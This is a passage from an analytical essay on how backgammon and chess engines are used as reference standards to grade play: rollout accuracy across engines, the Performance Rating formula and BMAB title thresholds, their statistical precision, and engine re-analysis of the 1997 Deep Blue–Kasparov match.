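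XG2's best setting, Roller++, lost 4.232 points, and the next best, Roller+, lost 6.608. Both settings choose a move by running a short, truncated rollout. By this measure, the full rollouts that had been the standard two years earlier were slightly better than Roller+ and worse than Roller++.

But Roller++ and the new reference rollouts used the same engine. If XG2 misjudges some type of position, both will probably make the same mistake, and the score will not count it as an error. Part of the gap between 4.232 and 6.339 may therefore come from this shared bias. According to the summary, some of the 6.339 must be errors in the new rollouts, though the old ones presumably account for much more of it.

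The two studies also graded the same five settings of XG1. Each setting's total error was 12 to 19 per cent lower when measured against XG2's rollouts than against GNU Backgammon's. This could be because XG2's rollouts are more accurate and GNU Backgammon's had counted good moves as errors, or because XG2's rollouts share XG1's tendencies. The totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

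However, the old standard's errors averaged only about 1.3 millipoints per position (6.339 points over some 5,000 disputed positions), much less than the errors it was used to measure. Snowie 4, for example, had lost 45.003 points, so the old standard's errors could not have changed its place behind XG1.

eXtreme Gammon, the company that makes XG, publishes the 2012 results with slightly different totals, including 4.097 for Roller++, and concludes that Roller+ makes a sixth of the errors Snowie does. But the Snowie figure on its page is still the 2010 one, from GNU Backgammon's rollouts, so the comparison mixes two standards.

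The newer engine was not always right. eXtreme Gammon's *Analyzed Games* describes one session of 200 games by XG1, with most moves rolled out. When the two engines disagreed, XG2 had the better choice 137 times and XG1 80 times.

Mistakes that all the engines made did not count against any of them, because positions on which the engines agreed were not rolled out. The positions came from games between engines, which may differ from human games, for instance by including fewer back games.

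### Back games

Norm Wiggins based *Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a book of well over a hundred positions chosen for study, on Jellyfish rollouts. For the web page *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, Timothy Chow entered every position into XG and had a friend roll out the doubtful ones with XG2. He found three dramatic disagreements and seven other notable ones. In one, Jellyfish's choice was an error of 124 millipoints. In another, a play that Wiggins had not mentioned was best by 39 millipoints. XG's equities often differed substantially from Jellyfish's even where both engines ranked the plays the same way, as one would expect if most of Jellyfish's errors cancelled when plays were compared.

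The corrections to Walter Trice's textbook *Backgammon Boot Camp* (Fortuitous Press) are more concentrated in one chapter. Trice began the book in 2001 using Snowie 3, and the publisher later listed all 26 positions where XG2's result contradicted the old one. Fifteen are in the chapter on back games, which accounts for about 70% of the total equity involved. The publisher thought the ten errors of 40 millipoints or more needed a note in the text, and seven of those are in the same chapter.

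Eight of the fifteen are doubling decisions, and in all eight XG2 rated the position of the player with the back game more highly than Snowie had. By XG2's evaluation, four players should not have doubled against back games, three who refused a double should have accepted, and one who accepted should have refused because the opponent with the back game had just hit a shot. That acceptance was the largest error in the list, at 169 millipoints, and Trice had already called Snowie's verdict on it "very surprising." If corrections were equally likely to go either way, all eight would favour the back game only once in 256 times.

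This bias, like Jellyfish's in the position that Zare rolled out, arises because one side has most of the hard decisions. The player waiting for a late hit must keep the remaining checkers in useful positions for many turns, while the opponent mostly has to bring checkers home safely. Woolsey thought that timing, the ability to wait without wrecking one's own position, was one of the weakest parts of Snowie's game. In one of his 21 positions, he had accepted a double with a back game, which was a mistake according to Snowie's evaluation. The rollout lowered the opponent's equity after doubling from 1.096 to 0.859, which made accepting clearly right. He suspected that a rollout with deeper search would favour the back game even more.

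Engines probably learn back games poorly because they seldom play them. A network trained on its own games learns mostly from positions its own moves lead to. Woolsey raised a similar possibility when Snowie misjudged a position in which the opponent had given up the block on the sixth point. Nearly every position in Snowie's training would have included that block.

*PureTD*, which describes a new engine that Alexander Strehl trained entirely by self-play, reports that the weakness persists. About two in every million games reach a complicated back game that neither engine evaluates correctly, and both sides keep redoubling. In a series of ten million games against GNU Backgammon, PureTD won one at a stake of 2^27, or about 134 million points. That game accounted for 84% of all the points won or lost in the series, and Strehl had to cap the score of every game at 128 points to get a usable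 average.

Analysts have constructed positions in which repeated redoubling appears to be correct for both players. Although nobody has proved it, the average result in such a position might never settle as more games are played, in which case the position would have no equity for an engine to estimate.

### Rival standards in 2026

XG2, released in 2011, is still the most common reference standard, and backgammon organisations award titles based on its grades. It is closed-source, and its training is undocumented. GNU Backgammon is free and open, and *Play and Analyse Backgammon with GNUBG*, from the game site PlayStrategy, calls it the community's analysis standard. But Backgammon Galaxy, a site for online play, says players have made little use of it for two decades because it is slow and awkward. Galaxy now sells analysis by its own faster version of GNU Backgammon.

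Galaxy tested that version on 1,721 positions in which one of its users had blundered. It used both XG and GNU Backgammon to roll out the equity of doubling and of not doubling, with 1,296 trials per rollout. The two engines' results differed by 17.0 millipoints on average. Galaxy then compared each quicker setting with each set of rollouts. The table gives the average differences in millipoints, with plies counted as each engine counts them.

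| Setting | From XG's rollouts | From GNU Backgammon's rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 4-ply | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| XG, 4-ply | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Galaxy's Deep Rollout | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| XG Roller++ | 21.6 | 21.4 |

Galaxy ran this test on its own product. Of the two strongest settings, Galaxy's Deep Rollout is slightly more accurate than XG's Roller++ when judged by GNU Backgammon's rollouts and clearly less accurate when judged by XG's. Roller++ scores almost the same on both, which supports its 2012 result, since GNU Backgammon's rollouts do not favor XG's settings.

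The table also gives a rough measure of that advantage. GNU Backgammon's ordinary settings came 4 to 6 millipoints closer to its own rollouts than to XG's. BGBlitz, an engine unrelated to either, also came closer to GNU Backgammon's rollouts, but by only about 2 millipoints in most settings. The home advantage is therefore a few millipoints, which is small compared with the 17 millipoints between the two engines' rollouts.

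Luck explains part of the 17-millipoint difference. XG2's rollouts of doubling decisions on Chow's page have margins of error of 3 to 9 millipoints with 5,184 trials. With a quarter as many trials, the margins would double, and two rollouts by the same engine would differ by perhaps 3 to 10 millipoints on average. Most of the remainder presumably comes from differences in how the engines play.

A difference of 17 millipoints hardly matters when a player has blundered away 100, but it can change which choice is rated best in a close doubling decision. Galaxy admits that it is hard to decide which rollout to trust.

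*PureTD* reports a much larger disagreement. A player entering with a 5-2 could hit an enemy checker on the third point or make a quieter play. In XG's rollout, the hit was a blunder that lost at least 200 millipoints. GNU Backgammon's rollout also favoured a quiet play, but only by a small margin, while PureTD's own rollout favoured the hit by about 100 millipoints. XG and PureTD thus differed by roughly 300 millipoints or more, and each of the three engines would have graded a human player's move differently.

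At least four strong new engines appeared in 2026, and they could help to settle such disputes. But the three whose training is documented, Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN, all learned from GNU Backgammon's evaluations or rollouts. When one of them agrees with GNU Backgammon, the agreement may only reflect that training.

Matches between engines don't require a reference standard, but they take a very long time. In the thread *New Release*, which Whittington (2026) started to announce Backgammon-NN, a tester named Mark Young reported 1,000 11-point matches between it and GNU Backgammon at 4-ply. Backgammon-NN won 514 and lost 486. Young put its true winning rate between 48.3% and 54.5%, so the result does not show which engine is better. If its true rate were 51.4%, it would take about 5,000 matches for the lead to reach two standard errors.

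Strehl's engine can choose moves without lookahead, fast enough to play millions of games, so he could compare XG's grades with actual results. He had Roller++ grade PureTD playing without lookahead and GNU Backgammon playing at three depths. Plies in the table follow GNU Backgammon's count, and the last column gives GNU Backgammon's average result against PureTD.

| Engine | Average loss per decision, by Roller++ (millipoints) | Result per game against PureTD (millipoints) |
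|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 0-ply | 4.4 | −85.2 |
| GNU Backgammon, 1-ply | 2.5 | −27.2 |
| PureTD, 0-ply | 1.6 | n/a |
| GNU Backgammon, 2-ply | 1.0 | +20.7 |

The grades ranked all four in the same order as the games did, although neither engine was trained by XG. XG2 evidently measures overall strength reliably, even for engines that play better than the human players it usually grades. It could still be wrong about the 5-2, because a few large errors in rare positions would hardly change an average over thousands of decisions.

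## Performance Rating: backgammon titles awarded by an engine

Strehl ranked four engines by the average equity they lost per decision, as XG measured it. Backgammon players rank one another by the same average. XG multiplies it by 500 and reports the result as a Performance Rating, or PR:

PR = 500 × equity lost / number of counted decisions.

A player who always agreed with XG would have a PR of 0. A player who loses 0.540 points of equity over 60 counted decisions loses an average of 0.009 points, or 9 millipoints, per decision, which gives a PR of 4.5. The player probably lost nothing on most of those decisions. In *Confidence intervals for PR*, Lasse Hjorth Madsen (2025) studied 163,530 decisions by himself and his online opponents. Both sides got 70 to 75% of their checker plays right. Madsen's PR was still 5.26, because he occasionally made a big mistake.

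Tournament matches go to the first player to reach an agreed number of points, and a point matters more at some scores than at others. In the extreme cases given in Madsen's *Explore EMG Normalization*, winning a point raises a player's chance of winning the match from 50% to 100% when both players need one more point, but by only about 4 percentage points at the start of a 17-point match. XG therefore expresses each error as a share of the stake, as though the players were in single games for money. An error of 0.05 raises PR by the same amount in both cases, although it lowers the chance of winning the match by 2.5 percentage points in the deciding game and by 0.2 at the start of a 17-point match.

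### Which decisions count

eXtreme Gammon leaves out the decisions that its program classes as obvious:

- forced moves;
- moves where the best and worst plays differ by less than 1 millipoint;
- positions where doubling and waiting have the same equity;
- positions where doubling would lose more than 0.200;
- positions so strong that playing on for a gammon is worth at least 0.200 more than doubling the opponent out;
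- positions where the equity is below −0.900 whether or not the player doubles, which usually happens to a player far behind in the match.

A double that a player actually makes always counts, and so does every decision to accept or refuse one.

The number of counted decisions therefore depends partly on what the player does. *Another issue with excluding "obvious" moves from the PR calculation* (Koca, 2017) gives the example of a player who trails 12–0 in a 17-point match and has a 4% chance of winning the game. Waiting has an equity of −0.910 and redoubling −0.937. The decision doesn't count if the player correctly waits, but redoubling counts as an error of 27 millipoints, which would raise the PR of 4.5 in the example above to 4.65.

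The same rule can also lower a PR. If doubling and waiting have equal equity, doubling adds a decision with no error, and the PR falls from 4.5 to 4.43. A player could in principle exploit this, though such positions are probably too rare to affect an average over many matches.

### The same play under three definitions

Snowie and GNU Backgammon both multiply the lost equity by 1,000, but Snowie averages it over both players' rolls and GNU Backgammon over the player's own real decisions. If the player in the example rolled 66 times and the opponent 64, the three scores are:

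| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Snowie error rate | 0.540 × 1,000 / 130 | 4.2 |
| GNU Backgammon error rate | 0.540 × 1,000 / 60 | 9.0 |
| XG's PR | 0.540 × 500 / 60 | 4.5 |

The factor of 500 was chosen to make XG's scores resemble the Snowie scores most players knew. Shaw (2024) recalls in *Skill level names*, a message to GNU Backgammon's mailing list, that XG's author adopted GNU Backgammon's method and halved the result for this reason. Halving is about right if GNU Backgammon's rate is roughly double Snowie's, as Shaw says. *Statistics model*, the documentation for blunderDB, a program that stores analysed positions, also puts the ratio at about two. But GNU Backgammon's manual gives a ratio of 1.4, at which a player who switched from Snowie to XG would see a score 30% lower for the same play.

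Programs that follow the same principle still differ slightly. GNU Backgammon treats a double as close if it is within 0.160 of being right, while XG's limit is 0.200. In three test matches, blunderDB's PR differed from XG's by up to 0.10, although both used XG's analysis.

The verbal labels vary much more. Snowie labels an error rate under 4.4 "world-class", which would include the player in the example. XG also labels a PR of 4.5 "World Class", according to *eXtreme Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki. GNU Backgammon labels the same play "Advanced", which its *Overall rating* places below "Expert", "World Class" and "Supernatural".

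eXtreme Gammon rejects Snowie's formula because it rewards pointless moves. A player who is certain to lose can improve the score by playing ten more moves instead of resigning. Suppose a player blunders away 0.200 on the first decision, gets hit, and then has no choice for the next 20 turns. If the opponent also rolls 21 times, Snowie's rate is 4.8, a respectable score, and the PR is 100.

Timothy Chow (2017), who opened the thread where Koca gave his example, pointed out that leaving out forced moves also has a drawback. Some errors tend to get a player's checkers trapped, and the forced turns that follow don't count. An error of 0.100 followed by ten real decisions gives a PR of 4.5, while the same error followed by 30 gives 1.6. PR therefore gives extra weight, beyond their frequency in play, to mistakes that lead to fewer counted decisions. Chow still did not want to change the definition,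 because he thought one flawed standard was better than endless tinkering.

### The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body

The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB), whose executive board dates from 2014, awards titles according to Performance Rating (PR). The thresholds in the table come from the United States federation (USBGF) page *Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB)*, and the last column adds the equivalent in lost equity.

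| Title or level | Highest PR | Millipoints lost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Super Grandmaster | 2.5 | 5 |
| Grandmaster | 4 | 8 |
| Master | 6.5 | 13 |
| Advanced | 10 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 16 | 32 |

GNU Backgammon's developers discussed adopting these levels in 2024. One participant, Francesco Ariis, suspected "vanity sizing", because the PR range for "Intermediate" mostly corresponded to "Beginner" on the program's own scale, and the worst part of the range fell under "Awful!".

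Only live matches of at least seven points, played with a clock, count towards a title. Organisers film the matches and players transcribe them. BMAB checks some or all of the transcriptions against the videos. It analyses the transcriptions with XG's "World Class" settings, but widens the search interval to "Gigantic" so that XG examines more candidate plays in depth. It counts mistaken resignations as errors.

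Players earn experience points equal to the length of each match, so an 11-point match earns them 11. BMAB averages a player's Performance Rating over their most recent matches, going back until the matches total at least 300 experience points. It counts the match that reaches 300 in full, so a player who plays only 11-point matches is rated on the last 28. If a player has fewer than 300 points, BMAB averages the whole record.

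BMAB analyses every match at least twice and keeps the analysis with the lowest PR. The results can differ between runs, presumably because XG settles some decisions with short rollouts, which use random dice. Keeping the lowest PR favours the player. If two runs differ by 0.10, the recorded PR is 0.05 below their average. Playing more matches doesn't remove this bias, since BMAB applies the rule to each one, but the bias is small compared with the PR gaps between titles.

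Players would gain far more by choosing which matches to submit, so the rules limit that choice. All matches in a BMAB tournament count, and players cannot opt out partway through. They can also submit matches from other tournaments, but they must name the event before it starts and then send in every match they declared, usually within two weeks. They must link to the tournament bracket, and the unedited videos must stay public while the matches are among the player's latest 300 points.

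BMAB removes players from its rankings after 18 months without a rated match, but they keep their titles permanently.

### How precise a 300-point average is

A player's PR varies from match to match even if the player's skill doesn't change, because some matches contain harder decisions than others. Madsen estimated this variation from the spread of his own errors. Their standard deviation was 0.038 points of equity per decision, or 19 on the PR scale. The 95% margin of error for an average of n decisions is therefore

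1.96 × 19 / √n.

A 17-point match gives each player about 230 decisions, so the margin of error on Performance Rating (PR) is ±2.5. A player whose long-run PR is 5 could easily score 3 or 7 in a single match. The margin is smaller for stronger players because they make fewer large errors. Madsen put it at ±1.6 for one exceptionally strong player and ±3.5 for his typical online opponent.

Madsen applied the method to his own play in two qualifying tournaments for the Danish national team. He played eight 11-point matches in each. His PR was 4.4 in 2024, over 1,244 decisions, and 6.4 in 2025, over 1,228. Each average has a standard error of about 0.54. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.76, so the difference of 2.0 is 2.6 standard errors. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 comparisons. Madsen's printed formula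 adds the two standard errors instead, which would make the difference only 1.85 standard errors, but his stated answer of 2.61 comes from the correct calculation. He chose this comparison because the second result had disappointed him, so it is weaker evidence of a real decline than those odds would normally be.

At 230 decisions per 17 points, 300 points contain about 4,060 decisions. Over that many, Madsen's own margin would be ±0.6 and the very strong player's would be ±0.4. The gaps between BMAB's titles are 1.5 PR between Super Grandmaster and Grandmaster, 2.5 between Grandmaster and Master, and 3.5 between Master and Advanced. A 300-point average can therefore distinguish a typical Grandmaster from a typical Master, but it can easily put a player close to a threshold on the wrong side.

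Performance Rating works less well for finer grades, such as BMAB's classes of grandmaster. According to WBGF's *Thomas Tenland becomes G1 (Grandmaster Class 1)!* (2021), Tenland reached class 1, for players below 3, with an average of 2.92. The next title starts at 2.5, so class 1 is only half a point wide, about the same as the margin of error on either side of a player's average.

Because titles are permanent, luck matters more for players near a threshold. With a margin of ±0.38, a player whose long-run PR is 2.7, slightly too high for Super Grandmaster, has about a 15% chance of averaging 2.5 or lower over any particular 300 points. Over five separate runs of 300 points, the chance of doing so at least once is about 56%. The true chance is higher because BMAB uses a rolling average, updated after every match, which gives the player many more opportunities.

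The real margins are probably somewhat wider than these. Madsen checked his method by resampling his own decisions and got almost the same result, but both calculations appear to treat each decision as independent. Hard decisions tend to cluster, since one complicated game can produce a series of them.

### PR and winning

Errors in a single match are a poor guide to who won it. Free Range Statistics' *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) used XG's analysis of about 650 online matches by one player. A model given only the difference in the two sides' average errors picked the winner 65.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model given only XG's measure of luck was right 97.9% of the time, and one given both was right 99.7% of the time. The last figure is high almost by definition, because luck and errors together account for nearly the whole result.

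Larger samples show how much a given gap in PR is worth. Chow (2023) reports a study by Art Benjamin, Richard Stubbe and Susan Martonosi of about 19,000 matches from an online site. If D is the difference in PR, and is at least 1, they estimated the better player's percentage of wins as

50.32 + 2.23 × D.

A player with a PR of 2 would therefore beat a player with a PR of 5 about 57% of the time. Unexpectedly, match length made no difference in the range from 5 to 17 points. One proposed explanation is that errors have little effect on the chance of winning until near the end of a match.

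A later analysis by Benjamin and Hal Heinrich did find an effect of match length. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference* summarises their results from 3.3 million matches. Players with a 10 PR advantage won between 59.7% and 73.4% of matches, depending on length. The earlier formula gives 72.6%, near the top of that range. Luck matters most in the shortest matches, so much of the disagreement may be because the new data included 1-point and 3-point matches, which the first study had left out.

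PR can also be converted into an Elo rating. Backgammon servers use a version of Elo's formula that includes the match length N:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000)),

where P is the better player's chance of winning and D is now the difference in rating. XG's conversion, as Kris Yotam's wiki gives it, puts a PR of 2.5 at 2162 and a PR of 5 at 2077, a difference of 85 rating points. The formula turns this into a 55.4% chance of winning a 5-point match and a 60.0% chance of winning a 17-point match. For the same gap in PR, Benjamin, Stubbe and Martonosi's formula gives 55.9% at either length. The two methods agree on short matches, but the Elo formula promises the better player more in long ones.

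Older evidence suggests that the Elo formula overstates the effect of match length. In a 1998 post, reprinted by MK (2023) in *Circular Circus*, Jim Williams compared the formula with about 40,000 results from one server. The formula fitted best when 3-point matches counted as 1.6 points long and 5-point matches as 2.1. Williams had expected a smaller effect in the same direction.

No conversion from PR to Elo can work for every group of players, because Elo ratings depend on who else is playing. Free Range Statistics describes a hypothetical server restarted with expert engines as its only users. Each would begin at 1500 and stay near there, since they would win and lose about equally often against each other. On the real server, the same engines had ratings of about 2100. The analyst had a PR of about 11 and a rating of 1800, while XG's conversion predicted 1663.

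### Scoring errors as well as wins

Some events give prizes for both match results and Performance Rating (PR). At a BMAB tournament in Britain in February 2023, Emad Salib won all six of his matches, but the prize for the best PR went to Oliver Squire, who averaged 3.00, according to UKBGF, the British federation. Tenland told WBGF that, money aside, he would rather become a Super Grandmaster than win the world championship, because the title would reflect skill while the championship would depend largely on chance.

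The Ultimate Backgammon Championship, run by Backgammon Galaxy, awards one point for winning each 7-point match and one for having the lower error rate. The final consists of twelve matches, so 24 points are at stake. In the 2020 final, Hideaki Ueda averaged an error rate of 2.61, one of the lowest in the event's history, but lost 14–10 to Masayuki Mochizuki, according to Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final*.

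The error point separates players better than the match point does. If the long-run PRs of two very strong players differ by 1, the formula from the 19,000 matches gives the better player a 53% chance of winning a match. With Madsen's margin for a very strong player, scaled down to a 7-point match, that player has roughly a 71% chance of finishing with the lower PR.

Even so, twelve matches are too few to separate the best players. In the 2025 final, Zdenek Zizka beat Thomas Myhr 14–10 with an average PR of 2.72 to Myhr's 2.78. The difference of 0.06 is about an eighth of a millipoint per decision. Backgammon Galaxy's figure of six thousandths of a point is fifty times too high. If the engine graded them correctly, the two players lost almost the same equity in that final. But each average has a margin of about ±0.7 over 84 points of play, so the figures can't show who is the better player.

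The engine's settings could decide a close result, so earlier championship rules provided for repeat analysis. XG first graded the matches with its normal search interval. If two players were level on points and within 0.07 PR of each other, the organisers analysed the matches again with a wider interval, and then with the widest if the gap was still that small. Backgammon Galaxy's *Official Rules* said this was to avoid crowning a winner through "soft analysis settings". For 2026, Backgammon Galaxy replaced XG with its own Deep Rollout, which uses GNU Backgammon. The championship's ranking list goes back to 2020, so it mixes results graded by different engines unless Backgammon Galaxy has graded the old matches again.

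The ranking list also uses each player's best tournament. A PR from a tournament as long as the final has a margin of ±0.7, so a player who has entered many times is likely to rank higher than an equally good player who has entered once. BMAB avoids this problem by ranking players on their latest 300 points. The championship also has its own titles. A player with a PR of 3.8 qualifies as a Grandmaster with BMAB but not with the championship, where the limit is 3.5.

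Backgammon Galaxy applies the same idea to ordinary online games. A player who wins the match and has the lower error rate earns 50% more rating points (Olsen, *Backgammon Galaxy's New Rating System*).

### Difficulty, opponents and deliberate errors

PR is used to compare players who have faced different decisions, so two equally skilled players can have different PRs if one gets harder positions. Chow recalls that the player Wilcox Snellings once asked others for their error rate "on tough problems", which would be far higher than their usual rate.

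The match score can have the same effect. Backgammon Galore's *Normalizing Errors* considers a player who needs one more point, is losing the current game and only wants to avoid a gammon. One careless play allows the gammon if the next roll is 4-4. The play is an error of 49 millipoints if the opponent needs two points, because a gammon then loses the match, but less than 2 millipoints if the opponent needs three, because a gammon is then hardly worse than a plain loss.

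Much of this variation evens out over 300 points, and Madsen's margins already allow for it because they come from the spread of errors in real matches. The effect of a player's style does not even out, since someone who often chooses back games will face hard decisions throughout a career, in the positions that engines have graded least reliably. Opponents also influence what kind of game develops. BMAB requires the outside tournaments it accepts to use a random draw, which stops players from choosing their opponents, but it does not adjust for the opponents' strength.

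PR also counts a move as an error if it would lose equity against a perfect opponent, even when it gains equity against the actual one. Suppose a play is 20 millipoints worse than the best play, but the actual opponent tends to misplay the resulting position and loses an average of 50 millipoints more than after the best play. The player gains a net 30 millipoints on average, but PR still records an error of 20.

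The same applies to doubling. XG converts points into chances of winning a match using a table that assumes two strong, equal players. An underdog may do better with a larger cube, because it leaves fewer decisions where the stronger player's skill can matter. GammonVillage's *Petko vs Lars in the WC Semi* describes a player named Pryadkin who deliberately redoubled whenever he had a chance to win 4, 8 or even 12 points at once. It recommends his match as a model for players with PRs between 4 and 7 who face the world's best.

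GNU Backgammon's luck-adjusted result gives credit for such plays. It starts with the actual result and removes the luck of both players' rolls, so an opponent's extra mistakes improve the player's score. The manual calls it an unbiased measure of the players' strengths, whereas its error-based estimates favour whichever engine did the analysis. If GNU Backgammon without lookahead analyses a game between itself and its stronger 2-ply version, the error-based estimate makes the weaker version the favourite. But the luck-adjusted result only compares two players, so a player could improve it by finding weaker opponents.

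## Deep Blue against Kasparov: strength measured by a match

Backgammon organisations award titles by engine grades because the dice decide so many matches. Chess has no dice, and until the late 1990s it had no engine strong enough to grade the best players, so programmers judged their programs mainly by results. The best-known result came in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match.

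### Rating programs before Deep Blue

A program could earn a rating by playing rated humans, but this took many games. Marsland complained in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* that programmers still had no acceptable way to estimate strength without "time-consuming and expensive" matches. Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had published the test in 1982 as a quicker way to estimate strength. It has 24 positions, each with a move that human experts considered best. In twelve of them, that move is tactical and brings a gain within a few moves. In the other twelve, it is a "lever", a pawn move that challenges the enemy pawns and whose benefit may lie further ahead than a program can search.

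Scores on the test matched ratings only loosely. In 1981 the top program, Belle, had a rating of 2150 and scored 18.25. CHAOS, rated 1820, scored 6, while BCP, with an estimated rating of 1685, scored 13. In 1989 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, won the world computer championship but scored 17 on the test, below Cray Blitz's 20. The 1981 scores included partial credit for moves lower on a program's list, so they are not strictly comparable with the 1989 scores.

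In position 23 of the test, 18 of the 21 programs tested in 1989 made the same bishop move, and only one chose the experts' pawn move. The programs probably lacked some knowledge about pawns, as Marsland thought. But the test scored programs against the experts' answer, so it would also have marked them wrong if the experts had been mistaken.

Marsland thought that 24 positions were too few and that programmers could tune a program to pass the test at the expense of its general play. He suggested that a better measure might be how good a program's moves were when it missed the best one. Average error measures this, but it requires a grader stronger than the player.

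### How Deep Blue worked

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit their machine's success to a special chess chip, massively parallel search, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Thirty IBM computers each controlled 16 of the chips. The computers searched the first moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies and evaluated the final positions. The whole system examined about 200 million positions a second. With about three minutes a move, it usually searched 11 or 12 plies deep, and the extensions followed forcing lines much further.

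The designers built the evaluation function by hand. It had more than 6,000 adjustable values, and the chips computed it in hardware, so adding chess knowledge did not slow the search. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing and improving this knowledge from August 1996.

Setting thousands of values by hand is difficult, so programmers also used games played by human experts to adjust them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Arthur Samuel described the basic method for checkers in 1967, and Thomas Nitsche was the first to describe it for chess, in 1982. The program scores the position after the expert's move and after each alternative. If an alternative scores higher, the programmer adjusts the evaluation to favour the expert's move.

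In 1987 the Deep Thought team tuned its evaluation on the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, described his related method for backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. His network received two of the available choices at a time and learned to predict which one the expert preferred. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Tesauro helped tune Deep Blue's evaluation with his neural-network methods.

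When engines were trained to match grandmasters' moves, their disagreements counted as errors. Players today do the reverse, using engines to find errors in human moves. The Deep Thought team found that agreeing with grandmasters more often did not necessarily mean playing better.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two fast games in 1989. He played Deep Blue under tournament conditions in Philadelphia in February 1996, and again in New York in May 1997, when the machine was about twice as fast.

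| Game | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | Draw | Draw |
| 4 | Draw | Draw |
| 5 | Kasparov won | Draw |
| 6 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |
| Total | Kasparov 4–2 | Deep Blue 3½–2½ |

In the rematch, Kasparov won the first game by giving up material for a better position, a trade that computers of the time judged badly. He lost the second and, despite good positions, only drew the next three. He lost the sixth in 19 moves and less than an hour because of a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says instead that he knew the move invited a strong knight sacrifice but expected the machine to retreat the knight.

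Deep Blue scored 3½ points in six games, or 0.583 per game, which Elo's formula converts into a lead of 58 rating points. The standard error of that average is about 0.15, or roughly 100 rating points. Within two standard errors of its score, Deep Blue could be anywhere from about 160 points weaker than Kasparov to about 350 points stronger.

If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been equally strong and drawn half their games on average, Deep Blue would still have won a six-game match 39% of the time. By a similar calculation, a machine 100 rating points weaker than Kasparov would have won about one match in ten. At the same rate of scoring, Deep Blue's lead would have reached two standard errors after about 70 games. Adding the 1996 games doesn't help, because IBM changed the machine between the matches.

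These calculations also assume that one game does not affect the next. Kasparov wrote that the second game "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration in the games that followed. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Deep Blue was not yet better than the best humans, because Kasparov had played better chess but failed to use his chances.

### The resignation in game 2

Deep Blue had White in game 2 and slowly squeezed Kasparov's position. On move 36 it could have used its queen to go after two weak pawns, as most programs of the time would have done, but it exchanged a pair of pawns instead. On the next move it placed its bishop on e4, which ended Black's hopes of counterplay. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had played this way and suggested that a human had intervened.

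Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the pawn exchange to ordinary search. Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, but then found that it would give Kasparov compensation, so it spent about 15 minutes looking for something better. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reports that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all chose the same exchange. Komodo also found that the queen move was good if White followed it with the bishop move, so Deep Blue had more than one strong choice.

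On move 45 Deep Blue, playing White, moved its rook to a6, attacking Kasparov's queen, and Kasparov resigned. Exchanging queens would have lost. But he could have moved his queen to e3, let Deep Blue take his bishop, and then moved his rook to e8. According to The Independent, his queen would then have either won back a bishop or given perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. Deep Blue had also missed this, and its log gives an evaluation of +1.62 for White when it moved the rook.

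Players on the internet soon found the queen move. One computer suggested a reply that seemed to win for White, but further analysis found a defence. The Independent reported that during the third game C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced that the machine had analysed the position for several minutes and evaluated it as a draw.

Later engines have mostly rated the position as close to equal. In the computer-chess forum post *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, JBNielsen had Rybka 4 analyse every move for 30 seconds. Its evaluation fell from +1.64 before the rook move to −0.10 after it. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reports that Komodo 8 gave White +0.40 after four seconds. A reader replied that a deeper search by the same engine found no perpetual check, and that Kasparov's best hope was an ending a pawn down.

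That would not settle the result, since many endings a pawn down are drawn. In the 2017 forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Tsvetkov argued that White wins in about 90% of the possible lines. Both lines that he and other participants played out with engines ended in draws. For one pawn ending, his copy of Stockfish gave White an advantage of at least seven pawns, while another participant's copy gave 0.00. The two disagreed about whether they had entered the same position.

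The position Kasparov resigned has 20 pieces, far too many for a tablebase, so its game value is still unknown. On this evidence, a draw is more likely than a win for White, but a share of winning lines doesn't settle this, because Black needs only one defence that always works.

### Both players graded by later engines

IBM published Deep Blue's logs in 2000, so Silver could compare its evaluations with those of Komodo 8 and with grandmaster John Nunn's notes. In game 1, Deep Blue advanced a pawn to g4 on its 22nd move and rated its own position about a quarter of a pawn worse than White's. Komodo's evaluation changed from −0.14 to +0.62 with that move, an error of 0.76 pawns. One reader cautioned that the top engines of 2014 sometimes differed by 0.40 pawns on the same position.

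Komodo's analysis also changed the verdict on two of the draws. Schaeffer and Plaat had reported that Kasparov missed at least one win in game 4, and in 1998 Nunn still believed that a pawn move on move 51 would have won. Silver found that Komodo could hold the position for White with a rook move, which it evaluated at 0.00. Deep Blue's log contains the same rook move as its planned reply. Silver also reports that in game 5 Komodo found a check on move 44 that it evaluated as winning for Kasparov. Nunn had suspected that a rook move was better there but had not found the right one.

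Silver concluded that Kasparov was still the stronger player. ChessBase, which published his articles, sells Komodo, but his conclusion doesn't make Komodo look better, and Schaeffer and Plaat had already reached it without a strong engine. JBNielsen's averages suggest the opposite. He converted each player's average error per move into a rating, but warned readers not to take the results too seriously.

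| Match | Kasparov | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2661 | 2713 |
| 1997 | 2658 | 2837 |

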